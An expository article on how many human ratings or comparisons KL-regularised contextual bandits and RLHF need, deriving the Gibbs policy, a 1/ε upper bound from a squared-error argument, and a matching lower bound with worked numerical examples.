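# How many samples KL-regularised contextual bandits and RLHF need, and how two-stage data collection attains the bound

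## What is being learned, and which samples are counted?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for adjusting a trained language model so that people like its answers better. Developers have used it on systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and LLaMA2. They start from a model already fine-tuned on example answers, ask people to judge some of its responses, fit a second model (the reward model) that predicts those judgements, and then use reinforcement learning to shift the language model towards responses with a high predicted reward. They usually also subtract from the reward a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Collecting human judgements takes time and money, so it matters how many the procedure needs. Theorists study that number in a simplified version of RLHF, the contextual bandit.

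In a contextual bandit problem, the learner repeatedly sees a context, picks an action, and observes a noisy reward for that action alone. Its actions do not affect later contexts. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) applies this framework to language models. The prompt x is the context, the response a is the action, and the model is a policy π, where π(a|x) is the probability of response a given prompt x. A whole response counts as one action, however long it is. This simplifies the mathematics, but it makes the set of actions enormous and excludes conversations where one reply affects the next prompt.

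Feedback comes as ratings or comparisons. A rating attaches a number to a single response. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer project, labellers score each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In mathematics, a 0 for a wrong answer and a 1 for a right one is often enough. A comparison shows someone two responses to the same prompt and records which one they prefer. People find comparisons easier to give, but Zhao and colleagues point out that they are harder to learn from because the learner never observes the reward itself.

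### The regularised objective

Maximising only the fitted reward tends to work badly, because people can judge only a tiny share of the possible responses and the reward model is unreliable on the rest. The resulting answers may be full of bold type and emoji because the reward model scores those highly. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a "safety reward" whose maximiser avoids answering. They also object that the maximiser of a plain reward is typically deterministic, with one fixed answer per prompt, whereas a generative model should keep some variety.

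The standard remedy is to maximise

J(π) = E[R⋆(x, a)] − (1/η) · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))].

The first term is the expected reward when a prompt is drawn from a fixed distribution and the policy π produces a response. R⋆ is the true mean reward, which most of the theory takes to lie between 0 and 1, though some papers allow a larger range from 0 to B. In the second term, π_ref is the reference policy, normally the fine-tuned model from which training starts. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) over responses from π. It is zero when the two policies agree, grows as they move apart, and is infinite if π produces a response that π_ref cannot, so the learner can only reweight responses that π_ref can already produce.

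The number η sets the relative weight of the two terms. A larger η means weaker regularisation, which lets the policy move further from the reference. Notation varies between papers, which causes confusion. Xiong and colleagues use η for the multiplier of the KL term, which is the inverse of η as defined above. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, calls that multiplier β and describes it as a temperature, so β = 1/η. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, define η as it is defined here, so their "large regularization" case is the one with small η. The size of η also means little without the reward scale, because doubling every reward and halving η leaves the best policy unchanged.

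The best policy has a closed form, and the derivation takes a few lines. An appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper behind a popular method for training on comparisons without a separate reward model, goes through it in the β notation. Fix a prompt and any reward function R. Define

π_R(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(ηR(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(a) · exp(ηR(a)).

Here Z is just the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging the definition gives R(a) = (1/η) · log(π_R(a)/π_ref(a)) + (1/η) · log Z. Substitute this for R in the objective, and the π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

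E[R(a)] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = (1/η) · log Z − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_R).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments coincide, so the unique maximiser is π = π_R. This is the Gibbs policy for R: take the reference probabilities, multiply each by exp(ηR), and rescale. Writing π⋆ for the Gibbs policy of the true reward R⋆, the same line also shows how much any other policy loses:

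J(π⋆) − J(π) = (1/η) · E[KL(π ‖ π⋆)].

The running example has one prompt and two responses. The reference policy picks each response with probability one half, the true reward of the better response is higher by 0.2, and η = 5. The Gibbs policy multiplies the odds of the better response by exp(5 × 0.2) = e, so it picks that response with probability e/(1 + e), or about 0.73. With η = 0.5 the probability would be 0.52, close to the reference, and with η = 50 it would exceed 0.9999. The table sets the worse response's reward to zero and keeps η = 5.

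| Policy | Chance of the better response | Expected reward | KL penalty | Objective | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.024 |
| Optimal (Gibbs) | 0.73 | 0.146 | 0.022 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Always the better response | 1.00 | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.061 | 0.063 |

In the last row, a policy that always gives the better answer scores worse than one that tosses a coin, because at η = 5 the penalty for never giving an answer that the reference policy gives half the time outweighs the gain in reward. The theorems concern this target, whether or not it is a sensible one for a real language model.

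### Gap, sample complexity and regret

The shortfall in the table is the suboptimality gap, J(π⋆) − J(π), and ε denotes the gap that a learner is willing to accept. The sample complexity of a method is the number of ratings or comparisons after which it outputs a policy with a gap of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ for some small chosen δ. One sample is either a prompt with one rated response or a prompt with one compared pair. Unjudged text and computation are not counted. Zhao and colleagues assume a "planning oracle" that returns the Gibbs policy for any reward function, and they note that practitioners can approximate it, for example by rejection sampling (generating candidates and discarding some at random so that the rest follow the desired distribution). The bounds therefore concern how much information a learner needs from people and give little indication of computing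 time.

Some theorems instead bound regret, the sum of the gaps of all the policies the learner used. If a learner has total regret Reg(T) after T rounds and then picks one of its T policies at random, the expected gap of that policy is Reg(T)/T. Regret that grows like √T therefore corresponds to roughly 1/ε² samples, and regret that grows like log T corresponds to roughly 1/ε, up to a logarithm.

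Both measures refer to the regularised objective, so the theorems' guarantees may not carry over to raw reward. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regularised regret might not have optimal regret in the ordinary sense. In the running example, the regularised optimum collects a reward of 0.146 when 0.2 is available, and more data will not close that gap. Weakening the penalty, which means raising η, can narrow it. With a uniform reference policy over K responses, the regularised optimum falls short of the highest possible reward by at most log(K)/η, so a raw-reward accuracy of ε calls for η of about log(K)/ε, which grows as ε shrinks. Liu finds that, for problems with many steps, this returns the sample complexity to order 1/ε². Someone who uses the penalty only to reach the unregularised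 optimum should therefore not expect it to improve the order of the sample complexity.

At the other extreme, when ε is larger than η/8, the learner can return the reference policy without collecting any samples. With rewards between 0 and 1, that policy has a gap of at most η/8 (the one-step counterpart of another bound in Liu's paper). So a claim that every method needs some number of samples must be restricted to small ε.

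### What the learner knows beforehand

No learner could estimate an arbitrary reward for every possible response from a finite amount of feedback. The theory therefore assumes that the true reward R⋆ belongs to a known class of candidate reward functions, 𝓡. This assumption, called realisability, is a strong one for human judgement, and the sample bounds depend on it.

The size of the class 𝓡 then enters every bound. If 𝓡 is finite, its size is the number of functions in it. If it is infinite, its size is measured by a covering number. An ε-cover is a set of functions such that each member of 𝓡 is within ε of some function in the set at every prompt and response, and the covering number N_R(ε) is the number of functions in the smallest such set. For two responses with rewards anywhere between 0 and 1, an accuracy of 0.05 requires ten levels for each response and hence 100 functions. An accuracy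 of 0.005 requires 10,000. The bounds contain only the logarithm of the covering number, which rises from 4.6 to 9.2 in this example. With S prompts and A responses and no structure linking their rewards, the logarithm is proportional to S × A, which would be impractically large for language models. It can be far smaller if the class has structure. For example, if the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response, as Xiong and colleagues assume, the logarithm grows with d instead.

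When the feedback is a rating, the learner can fit R by least squares. Comparisons need one more assumption, a rule that connects rewards to choices. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which people prefer response a₁ to a₂ with probability

σ(R⋆(x, a₁) − R⋆(x, a₂)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the sigmoid function.

The learner then picks the reward function under which the recorded choices are most likely (maximum likelihood). In the running example, judges choose the better response with probability σ(0.2), about 0.55. A single comparison is weak evidence because the judges are so noisy, choosing the worse response about 45 times in 100. The optimal policy, which the learner should end up following, chooses the better response with probability σ(5 × 0.2), about 0.73.

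Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so adding 0.3 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the choice probabilities. The shift doesn't change the Gibbs policy either, because the normalising constant Z absorbs it. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) therefore uses the same objective for ratings and Bradley-Terry comparisons and changes only how the learner estimates R⋆. The Bradley-Terry model rules out circular preferences, where people favour A over B, B over C, and C over A. For those, the paper also analyses a general preference model without an underlying reward, where the objective becomes a game between two policies.

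### Where the samples come from

How much a judgement is worth depends on which response was judged. Suppose one kind of answer is excellent, but the reference policy produces it only once in a million attempts. A few thousand judged responses from that policy will almost surely include no example of it, so the reward model's score for it will be a guess. Coverage is how well the data-collecting policy reaches the responses that matter. Some papers define it by whether the reference policy produces the responses of a good policy often enough. Others define it by whether two candidate reward functions that agree on typical reference-policy responses must also nearly agree everywhere else. The data coverage coefficient D² measures this second kind, which can hold even when some responses are very rare, provided that common responses carry enough information about the rare ones. In the running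 example, coverage is no obstacle because the reference policy produces each response half the time.

Xiong and colleagues doubt that a finite dataset can cover a language model's space of prompts and responses, since that space grows exponentially with response length. Zhao and colleagues are more hopeful, because generating several responses from the reference policy and keeping the best one competes with carefully tuned reinforcement learning in open-ended conversation. That could hardly happen if good responses were almost absent from the reference policy. Neither observation measures the coefficients in the theorems.

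Three arrangements for collecting data recur, and results for one do not automatically carry over to another.

In the offline setting, the learner receives a fixed dataset and cannot collect more data. Ji and colleagues model the dataset as n independent draws of a context, an action from the reference policy, and a noisy reward. According to Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, the data often does come from the reference policy in practice.

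In a second arrangement, the learner collects data in a few rounds, updating its policy after each batch and using the new policy to collect the next. Industrial RLHF has looked much like this. Xiong and colleagues report that the teams behind Claude and LLaMA2 typically repeated the process about once a week, with crowdworkers judging the latest models, and that the LLaMA2 team began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the training mixture throughout. Xiong and colleagues formalise this as T batches of m comparisons each, with an optional offline dataset at the start. The two-stage method of Zhao and colleagues uses only two batches, one from the reference policy and one from an intermediate policy.

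In fully online learning, the setting Wang and colleagues study, the learner updates its reward estimate after every observation and uses the revised policy on the next prompt. Regret is the natural measure here because each policy answers a real prompt. The advantage is that feedback soon concentrates on responses the learner would actually give, but in practice people would have to wait for the model to update between judgements.

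### The open question

In an ordinary bandit, without a penalty, the number of samples grows like 1/ε² in the worst case, just as halving the margin of error in an opinion poll takes four times as many respondents. The penalty doesn't make the unknown reward easier to estimate, and up to early 2024 the analyses of RLHF as a regularised contextual bandit also gave 1/ε². For example, the bound of Xiong and colleagues is of order d²/ε² for a reward with d features, according to Ji and colleagues' summary of earlier work.

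Earlier work had hinted that the 1/ε² bounds for RLHF could be too pessimistic. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) gives algorithms for regularised multi-step problems whose sample complexity is of order 1/(λε), where λ is the weight of the penalty. These results cover finite and linear decision processes in which the learner explores by acting, but not general reward classes with human comparisons. The 1/ε² upper bounds showed how many samples suffice, but left open whether a learner with a KL penalty needs as many as one without.

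## Why can 1/ε samples suffice when ordinary bandits need 1/ε²?

After n ratings, the reward estimate is typically off by an amount proportional to 1/√n, with or without a KL term in the objective. The KL term changes how much loss a given error causes. Older analyses of RLHF treated the loss as proportional to the error, so halving the loss meant halving the error, which takes four times as many ratings. Under a KL penalty of fixed strength, the actual loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error once the error is small, so halving the loss takes only about twice as many ratings.

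### The older bound

Write R̂ for the fitted reward, π̂ for its Gibbs policy, and Δ = R̂ − R⋆ for the error at each prompt and response. Xiong and colleagues begin by adding and subtracting R̂ in the suboptimality gap, which gives

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = E_π̂[Δ] − E_π⋆[Δ] + (Ĵ(π⋆) − Ĵ(π̂)).

The subscript on E is the policy that generates the responses, and Ĵ is the regularised objective with R̂ in place of R⋆. The learner chose π̂ to maximise Ĵ, so the bracketed term cannot be positive. Xiong and colleagues also derive its exact value, −(1/η) · E[KL(π⋆ ‖ π̂)].

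If we drop the bracket, the gap is at most E_π̂[Δ] − E_π⋆[Δ]. In words, the learner loses by overrating the responses that its own policy favours and by underrating the ones that the best policy favours. Zhao and colleagues summarise how the older proofs continue from there. Suppose no policy of interest gives any response more than C times the probability that the reference policy gives it (C is the policy coverage coefficient). Then each of the two averages is at most C times the average size of the error on reference-policy data, and

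J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ 2C · E_ref|Δ| ≤ 2C · √(E_ref[Δ²]).

With n ratings of reference-policy responses, the mean squared error E_ref[Δ²] falls like 1/n. The bound on the gap therefore falls like C/√n, and reducing it to ε takes on the order of C²/ε² ratings.

With a fixed dataset, E_π̂[Δ] is hard to control because the same data determine both the errors and the policy, so the policy favours responses whose rewards happen to be overestimated. Xiong and colleagues handle this with pessimism. They subtract an allowance for uncertainty from the fitted reward, large enough that the resulting R̂ very probably lies below R⋆ everywhere. E_π̂[Δ] is then negative and drops out of the bound. The remaining error comes from underestimating the rewards of the comparison policy's responses, and it is at most about twice the allowance. Since the allowance is the width of a confidence interval, it shrinks like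 1/√n where the data are plentiful, and the number of samples needed is again of order 1/ε².

One version of their theorem keeps the negative KL term in the final bound, but the bound also contains a first-power term, so the KL term does not improve the rate.

### From the error to its square

For any policy π̂, the gap is exactly (1/η) · E[KL(π̂ ‖ π⋆)], as shown in the derivation of the Gibbs policy in the previous section. When π̂ is the Gibbs policy of an estimated reward, a second-order Taylor expansion expresses this KL divergence in terms of the reward error.

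Take a single prompt and define

Λ(R) = (1/η) · log Σ π_ref(a) · exp(ηR(a)).

Λ is the logarithm of the normalising constant Z, divided by η. It is also the highest value that the regularised objective can reach when the reward is R. The derivative of Λ with respect to the reward of one response, R(a), is π_R(a), the probability of that response under the Gibbs policy. The second derivative in the direction Δ is η · Var(Δ), where the variance is over responses drawn from π_R.

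The best achievable value is J(π⋆) = Λ(R⋆). The learned policy would achieve Λ(R̂) if its reward estimate were true, and since the estimate is off by Δ, it achieves J(π̂) = Λ(R̂) − E_π̂[Δ]. Subtracting,

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = Λ(R⋆) − (Λ(R̂) − E_π̂[Δ]).

The bracket is the tangent to Λ at R̂, evaluated at R⋆, because the slope of Λ at R̂ is the policy π̂. So the gap is the height of a curve above its own tangent. Anything proportional to the error is part of the tangent and cancels, which leaves the curvature. By Taylor's theorem there is a reward function f on the straight line between R̂ and R⋆ for which

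J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = (η/2) · Var_f(Δ) ≤ η · E_f[Δ²],

where both the variance and the average are over responses from the Gibbs policy of f. With many prompts, the same argument applies to the average over prompts.

The central lemma of Zhao and colleagues bounds the gap above by η · E_f[Δ²]. As printed, the lemma (their Lemma 3.9) mistakenly equates the gap with η times the variance. Their derivation, which expands a slightly different function, has a further factor γ between 0 and 1, and the proof in their appendix keeps it. Since γ is at most 1, the upper bound still holds, and so do the theorems that rest on it.

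The exact expression is a variance, so it is zero when the reward model scores every response to a prompt 0.3 too high, which doesn't change the Gibbs policy. The looser bound η · E_f[Δ²] is 0.45 for the same error when η = 5. The looser bound does little harm with ratings, because least squares estimates the overall reward level as well as the differences between responses, but the analysis for comparisons has to use the variance.

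The count of samples follows. Under the policy that produced the data, least squares over a reward class with covering number N_R has a mean squared error of order log N_R / n. If that also controls the error under the Gibbs policy of f, the gap is at most of order η · log N_R / n, and

n of order η · log N_R / ε

is enough. No method can improve on this order in general when ε is small, as the next section shows.

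This condition is not guaranteed to hold, because f lies partway to the unknown R⋆ and the learner cannot sample from f's Gibbs policy. Coverage still matters, but it now enters a bound of order 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Much of the later theory is about keeping coverage from multiplying that bound.

### Where the older proof lost a power

It is tempting to blame the dropped bracket, since that is where the older proof discards the KL term. But dropping it costs only a factor of about two. Combining the two exact expressions for the gap gives

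E_π̂[Δ] − E_π⋆[Δ] = (1/η) · E[KL(π̂ ‖ π⋆) + KL(π⋆ ‖ π̂)].

For small errors the two divergences are nearly equal, so the left-hand side is about twice the true gap and is still proportional to the squared error. The next line of the proof loses this squared dependence by bounding the averages E_π̂[Δ] and E_π⋆[Δ] separately. Their difference is the sum over responses of (π̂ − π⋆) · Δ. The two policies differ only because of the reward error Δ, by an amount roughly proportional to it, so the product is roughly proportional to the squared error. Bounding the averages separately ignores that π̂ and π⋆ are almost the same policy.

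The table shows how much this matters in the two-response example (true advantage 0.2, η = 5) when the learner has the worse response's reward right but underestimates the better one's. The older bound is the sum of the absolute values of the two averages, before any coverage coefficient increases it. The ratings column gives the number of 0-or-1 ratings, split equally between the responses, at which an error of the given size is typical in the noisiest case.

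| Estimated advantage | Error | Ratings | Chance of the better response | Older bound | Actual shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.246 | 0.0240 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.62 | 0.135 | 0.0056 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 400 | 0.68 | 0.071 | 0.0013 |
| 0.175 | 0.025 | 1,600 | 0.71 | 0.036 | 0.0003 |

The error halves from each row to the next. The older bound also roughly halves, while the actual shortfall falls to about a quarter. The drop is slightly more than fourfold because the intermediate policy moves towards the optimum, which splits its choices less evenly and so gives a smaller variance. By the last row, the older bound is more than a hundred times the actual shortfall.

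This algebra holds even if the true reward lies outside the learner's class. The assumption that it lies inside is needed only to make the squared error go to zero. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang et al., 2026) drops that assumption, and a quadratic inequality of this kind is a main part of its analysis. If the learner's best available reward function is off by up to 0.01 at some responses, the resulting loss is at most η × 0.0001 by the squared-error bound. Modest misspecification therefore causes little loss under strong regularisation, and more as η grows.

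### What happens without the penalty

An ordinary bandit learner, with no KL penalty, chooses the response with the highest estimated reward. When two responses have nearly equal estimated rewards, a tiny error can change which one ranks higher, and the policy then switches entirely from one to the other.

Suppose the two responses differ by only 0.004 and the learner must get an average raw reward within 0.001 of the best. It has to play the better response at least three quarters of the time, so it must find out which one is better. With n ratings, the typical error in the estimated difference is about 1/√n, so reducing the error to 0.004 takes about 62,500 ratings. More generally, the hardest problems for an accuracy of ε are those where the responses differ by a small multiple of ε, and telling them apart takes on the order of 1/ε² ratings. When the difference is large, the ordinary learner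 needs fewer ratings, since its chance of picking the wrong response falls exponentially with n. The 1/ε² rate describes the worst case over all problems.

With the KL penalty and η = 5, the optimal policy picks the better of two responses that differ by 0.004 only 50.5% of the time. After a few hundred ratings the learner still can't tell which response is better, but it no longer needs to, because choosing by coin toss has a gap of only about 0.00001.

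In this two-response problem the whole 1/ε bound fits in a few lines. Let e be the error in the estimated difference. Whatever policy f leads to, the variance of Δ is at most e²/4, so the gap is at most ηe²/8. With n ratings between 0 and 1, half on each response, the expected value of e² is at most 1/n. Hence

expected gap ≤ η/(8n).

For η = 5 and ε = 0.001, 625 ratings are enough on average, however close or far apart the two responses are. (A guarantee with high probability, which is what the theorems give, costs a logarithmic factor more.)

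### When raw reward is the goal

The factor η in the 1/ε bound keeps it consistent with the classical 1/ε² lower bound for ordinary bandits. Without this factor, one could run the regularised algorithm with a very weak penalty and solve the ordinary problem with fewer samples than the lower bound allows.

With a uniform reference policy over K responses, the penalty costs at most log(K)/η in raw reward, as noted earlier, so

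raw-reward shortfall ≤ regularised gap + log(K)/η.

Targeting raw reward requires an η of about log(K)/ε, which changes η/ε into log(K)/ε² and so restores the classical rate. In the two-response example with ε = 0.001, η rises from 5 to about 693, and the number of ratings enough to guarantee the expected gap rises from 625 to about 87,000.

The number of ratings needed stops rising once η reaches about 1/ε. However weak the penalty, the gap in the example is also at most |e|, so about 1/ε² ratings always suffice. The squared bound improves on this when η is well below 1/ε. Ji and colleagues find the same switch in the regret of a bandit with K actions and no contexts. When η is below about √(T/K), their algorithm's regret after T rounds is of order ηK · log²T. Above that threshold, regret grows like √(KT), up to logarithms, as in an ordinary bandit, and η no longer affects it. Regret of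 √(KT) over T rounds means an average gap of ε = √(K/T) per round, so their threshold is also η ≈ 1/ε.

A good reference policy makes this trade-off less severe. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* contains a more general version of the inequality above, which replaces log(K)/η with (1/η) · KL(expert ‖ reference) plus the gap between the expert's raw reward and the best raw reward. The expert can be any near-optimal policy. If the reference policy in the two-response example already gave the better response 99% of the time, the KL divergence from the best policy would be about 0.01 instead of 0.69. An η of 10 would then keep the KL term at about 0.001, whereas the 50/50 reference needed an η of 693.

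That paper obtains such a reference by imitating N expert demonstrations, which reduces the KL divergence to order 1/N. The learner can then use η of order 1/(Nε). Ignoring factors for the size of the problem, it needs on the order of 1/(Nε²) further trajectories, which is the classical rate divided by N. If N is of order 1/ε, the number of further trajectories is also of order 1/ε, even for raw reward.

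This result is weaker than it sounds because it assumes many near-optimal demonstrations. The paper acknowledges that when the expert is deterministic, a policy trained only to imitate that many demonstrations is already within order ε of the best, and fine-tuning on a reward model would not improve on it. The argument for fine-tuning therefore depends on experts that are random and somewhat suboptimal, for which imitation alone guarantees only an error of order √ε.

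### Where the 1/ε rate first appeared

The 1/ε rate predates its use in RLHF theory. In *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that explores an environment without rewards and tries to maximise the entropy, or unpredictability, of its trajectories. A bonus for policy entropy equals a KL penalty towards the uniform policy, up to a constant, so their method carries over to problems with a reward and an entropy bonus of weight λ (corresponding to 1/η).

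Their algorithm has two phases. In the first, the agent learns, for each state and each step of an episode, a policy that reliably reaches that state at that step. In the second, it mixes these policies to collect fresh trajectories, uses those trajectories to estimate the transition probabilities, and solves the regularised problem as if the estimates were exact. The number of trajectories is of order H⁸S⁴A/(λε), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. Because this is pure exploration, the agent is judged only on its final policy and is not penalised for bad actions during data collection.

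The proof uses the same curvature argument. Tiapkin and colleagues note that the gradient of the log-sum-exp function (Λ with a uniform reference, up to a constant) is the softmax policy, and that this gradient changes by no more than the error in its argument. For λ = 1, they conclude that the gap is at most half the expected squared error in the action values, taking the worst action at each state and summing over the steps of an episode. An accuracy of √ε in those values is therefore enough for a gap of ε, and reaching that accuracy takes on the order of 1/ε samples if samples can be drawn from any state and action.

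They also reconciled their result with the classical bound. The entropy bonus changes a policy's value by at most about λH, so getting within ε of the best raw reward requires λ of order ε/H, and the sample requirement becomes H⁹S⁴A/ε². (The paper prints λ as 1/(Hε), evidently a slip, since only ε/H gives its stated bound.) The best methods for the ordinary problem need far fewer samples, H³SA/ε², so regularising is a poor way to reach the unregularised optimum in their setting.

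The large powers of H and S also limit the benefit for the regularised problem. A simpler algorithm in the same paper needs about H³SA/ε² trajectories. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the 1/ε algorithm needs fewer only when ε is below λ/(H⁵S³), which is λ/100,000,000 for ten states and ten steps. *Demonstration-Regularized RL*, from later in 2023 and with several of the same authors, reduced the requirement to H⁵S²A/(λε), which moves the crossover in that example to λ/1,000. The 1/ε rate could therefore already save samples on small problems before anyone proved it for RLHF's contextual bandit.

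Zhao and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, their bound is the first of order 1/ε for KL-regularised contextual bandits, which seems fair. In their abstract they make the broader claim to be "the first to theoretically demonstrate the power of KL-regularization", which is hard to reconcile with the two papers of 2023. Ji and colleagues, who include two members of Zhao's team, later credited Tiapkin's group with the first 1/ε rate.

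Zhao and colleagues still made a substantial contribution. Their bound depends on log N_R instead of the number of states and actions, so it can stay useful for a language model. They replaced the worst-action error with an average over the responses of one policy, which regression on data from a suitable policy can control. They also proved a lower bound of the same order for small ε and extended the argument to human comparisons. However, they need an assumption about how well the reference policy covers the reward class, and the coefficient that measures this coverage can be arbitrarily large, as Ji and colleagues point out.

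## What is the smallest number of samples any method can need?

For a fixed η, the squared-error bound reduces the number of ratings needed from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε. Another method might need even fewer, perhaps order 1/√ε or log(1/ε). Ruling that out requires a lower bound, which must hold for every possible method, whereas proving that some number of ratings is enough requires only one method that succeeds with them.

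Zhao and colleagues prove such a bound. Their Theorem 3.6 holds for any η above 4, any ε below 1/256 and any algorithm. For each such choice there is a KL-regularised contextual bandit problem on which the algorithm needs at least the order of

min( η · log N_R(ε) / ε , log N_R(ε) / ε² )

ratings to reach a gap of ε. "At least the order of" means that the number of ratings is no smaller than this expression times a fixed positive constant, which does not depend on η, ε or the reward class.

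When ε is below 1/η, the first expression is smaller. It has the same order as the number of ratings that is enough under the squared-error bound given good data, so no method can improve on 1/ε in general. When ε is above 1/η, the second expression is smaller, and the learner needs at least on the order of 1/ε² samples, as in an ordinary bandit.

### A problem made of coin tosses

The proof constructs a problem that is hard for any method. There are M equally likely prompts, each with two responses, and a separate fair coin toss for each prompt decides which response is better. Ratings are 0 or 1. The better response gets a 1 with probability 1/2 + c and the worse one with probability 1/2, where c is a small number to be chosen later. The reference policy picks each response half the time.

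The learner knows M, c, the reference policy and the two possible reward levels, and is missing only the outcomes of the coin flips. A real developer would know much less. The learner can choose which response to have rated however it likes, using everything it has seen so far. It cannot choose the prompts, which arrive at random, so after T ratings it has seen each prompt T/M times on average. Since the coins are independent, ratings for one prompt give no information about any other.

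The random coins let one argument cover every algorithm. The arrangement of better and worse responses on which an algorithm does worst differs from algorithm to algorithm, so it is easier to calculate the algorithm's average gap over all 2^M arrangements. If the average exceeds ε, the gap exceeds ε for at least one arrangement, and that arrangement is the hard problem in the theorem.

### What T ratings can reveal

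Suppose two worlds differ only in how the coin fell for one prompt. The first response to that prompt is better in world 1, and the second is better in world 2. All other prompts behave identically in both worlds, so only ratings for this prompt help to tell the worlds apart.

After T ratings the learner outputs a policy. Let A be the event that this policy gives the first response a probability above one half. A good learner would make A likely in world 1 and unlikely in world 2. Whatever the learner does, though, its probability of favouring the wrong response in world 1 and its probability of doing so in world 2 add up to at least

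1 − |P₁(A) − P₂(A)|,

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities in the two worlds. (A policy that gives both responses exactly one half counts as wrong.) If the two worlds produce nearly the same data, A is about equally likely in both, and the learner can hardly do better than guess.

Pinsker's inequality makes "nearly the same data" precise. For any event A,

|P₁(A) − P₂(A)| ≤ √( KL(P₁ ‖ P₂) / 2 ).

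This KL divergence compares two distributions of data, not two policies, and has nothing to do with the penalty in the objective. It is convenient here because it adds up over successive ratings, even when the learner chooses each response in the light of earlier ratings. A single rating for this prompt contributes roughly 2c² when c is small. Zhao and colleagues use the safe but generous figure of 16c², which they calculate for success rates of 1/2 − c and 1/2 + c. With T/M ratings on average, the total is at most 16c²T/M, so the two probabilities of A differ by at most √(8c²T/M). Averaged over the two worlds, the chance of favouring the wrong response is therefore at least

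1/2 − (1/2) · √(8c²T/M).

The same holds for every prompt. If T is below M/(32c²), the square root is below one half, and the learner fails to favour the right response on at least a quarter of the prompts on average. Getting most prompts right therefore takes on the order of 1/c² ratings per prompt. So far the argument is the same as for an ordinary bandit, because the ratings do not depend on the objective.

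### What a wrong guess costs

The objective determines how much the learner loses on a prompt where it favours the wrong response. In an ordinary bandit, a policy that gives the better response a probability of at most one half loses at least c/2. Under the KL penalty, the loss is (1/η) · KL(π̂ ‖ π⋆), by the identity derived along with the Gibbs policy. Zhao and colleagues point out that the standard proof has to change here, because the loss must include the penalty as well as the reward.

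The optimal policy π⋆ gives the better response a probability of σ(ηc), which is above one half. Among the policies that don't favour the better response, the coin toss is the closest to π⋆ and so loses the least. Its loss works out as

(1/η) · log cosh(ηc/2), where cosh(u) = (e^u + e^(−u))/2.

For c = 0.2 and η = 5 this gives 0.024, the shortfall of the reference policy in the running example.

When ηc is small, the loss is close to ηc²/8. The optimal policy is then only slightly better than a coin toss, and its extra reward and KL penalty are both of order ηc². When ηc is large, the optimal policy picks the better response almost every time. A coin toss then loses c/2 in reward and avoids a KL penalty of (log 2)/η, which is negligible if η is large enough.

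For η = 1,000, the table compares the loss from a wrong guess with the number of ratings needed to avoid it. The ratings column shows 1/c².

| Advantage c | ηc | Ratings per prompt to detect it | Loss from tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 100,000,000 | 0.00000125 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.00012 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.0043 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 0.049 |

The table shows the theorem's two regimes. Between the first two rows, the loss rises by a factor of 96 while the number of ratings falls by a factor of 100, so the number of ratings is roughly inversely proportional to the loss. Between the last two rows, the number of ratings again falls by a factor of 100, but the loss rises only about elevenfold, so the number of ratings is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the loss.

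### Choosing the size of the difference

The remaining step is to choose c for a given ε. A small c makes the better response hard to identify, but if c is too small, the learner can make mistakes and still be within ε of the optimum. The hardest problem has the smallest c for which mistakes on a quarter of the prompts still put the learner more than ε from the optimum.

If ε is below 1/(64η), Zhao and colleagues choose c = 8√(ε/η), which keeps ηc below 1. The loss from a coin toss is then at least 0.12 · ηc², or about 7.7ε. A learner with fewer than M/(32c²) ratings is wrong on at least a quarter of the prompts and so has an average gap of at least 1.9ε, which is too much. Substituting the value of c gives

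T ≥ ηM / (2048ε).

If ε is at least 1/(64η), they choose c = 64ε, so that ηc is at least 1. The loss from a coin toss is now at least 0.12 · c, which is again about 7.7ε, and the same reasoning gives

T ≥ M / (131,072ε²).

They leave the constant in this second case unspecified; the figure here follows from the same arithmetic.

The proof thus changes regime at ε = 1/(64η), which is 0.0031 for η = 5 and 0.000016 for η = 1,000. The two expressions in the theorem are equal at a larger value, ε = 1/η. Between these two values of ε, the expressions differ by a factor of at most 64, which the unspecified constant absorbs, so the exact position of the change matters little. The proof establishes a change at ε of order 1/η, which is also where the sufficient number of ratings stops rising with η.

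For η = 5, 5/ε is always smaller than 1/ε², because the theorem requires ε to be below 1/256. A weaker penalty, such as η = 1,000, saves samples only if the learner needs a very accurate answer, with ε below 0.001. At ε = 0.002 the minimum is 250,000 times log N_R, the same as without a penalty. At ε = 0.0005 it is 2 million times log N_R, half of the unregularised figure, and at ε = 0.0001 it is 10 million times log N_R instead of 100 million.

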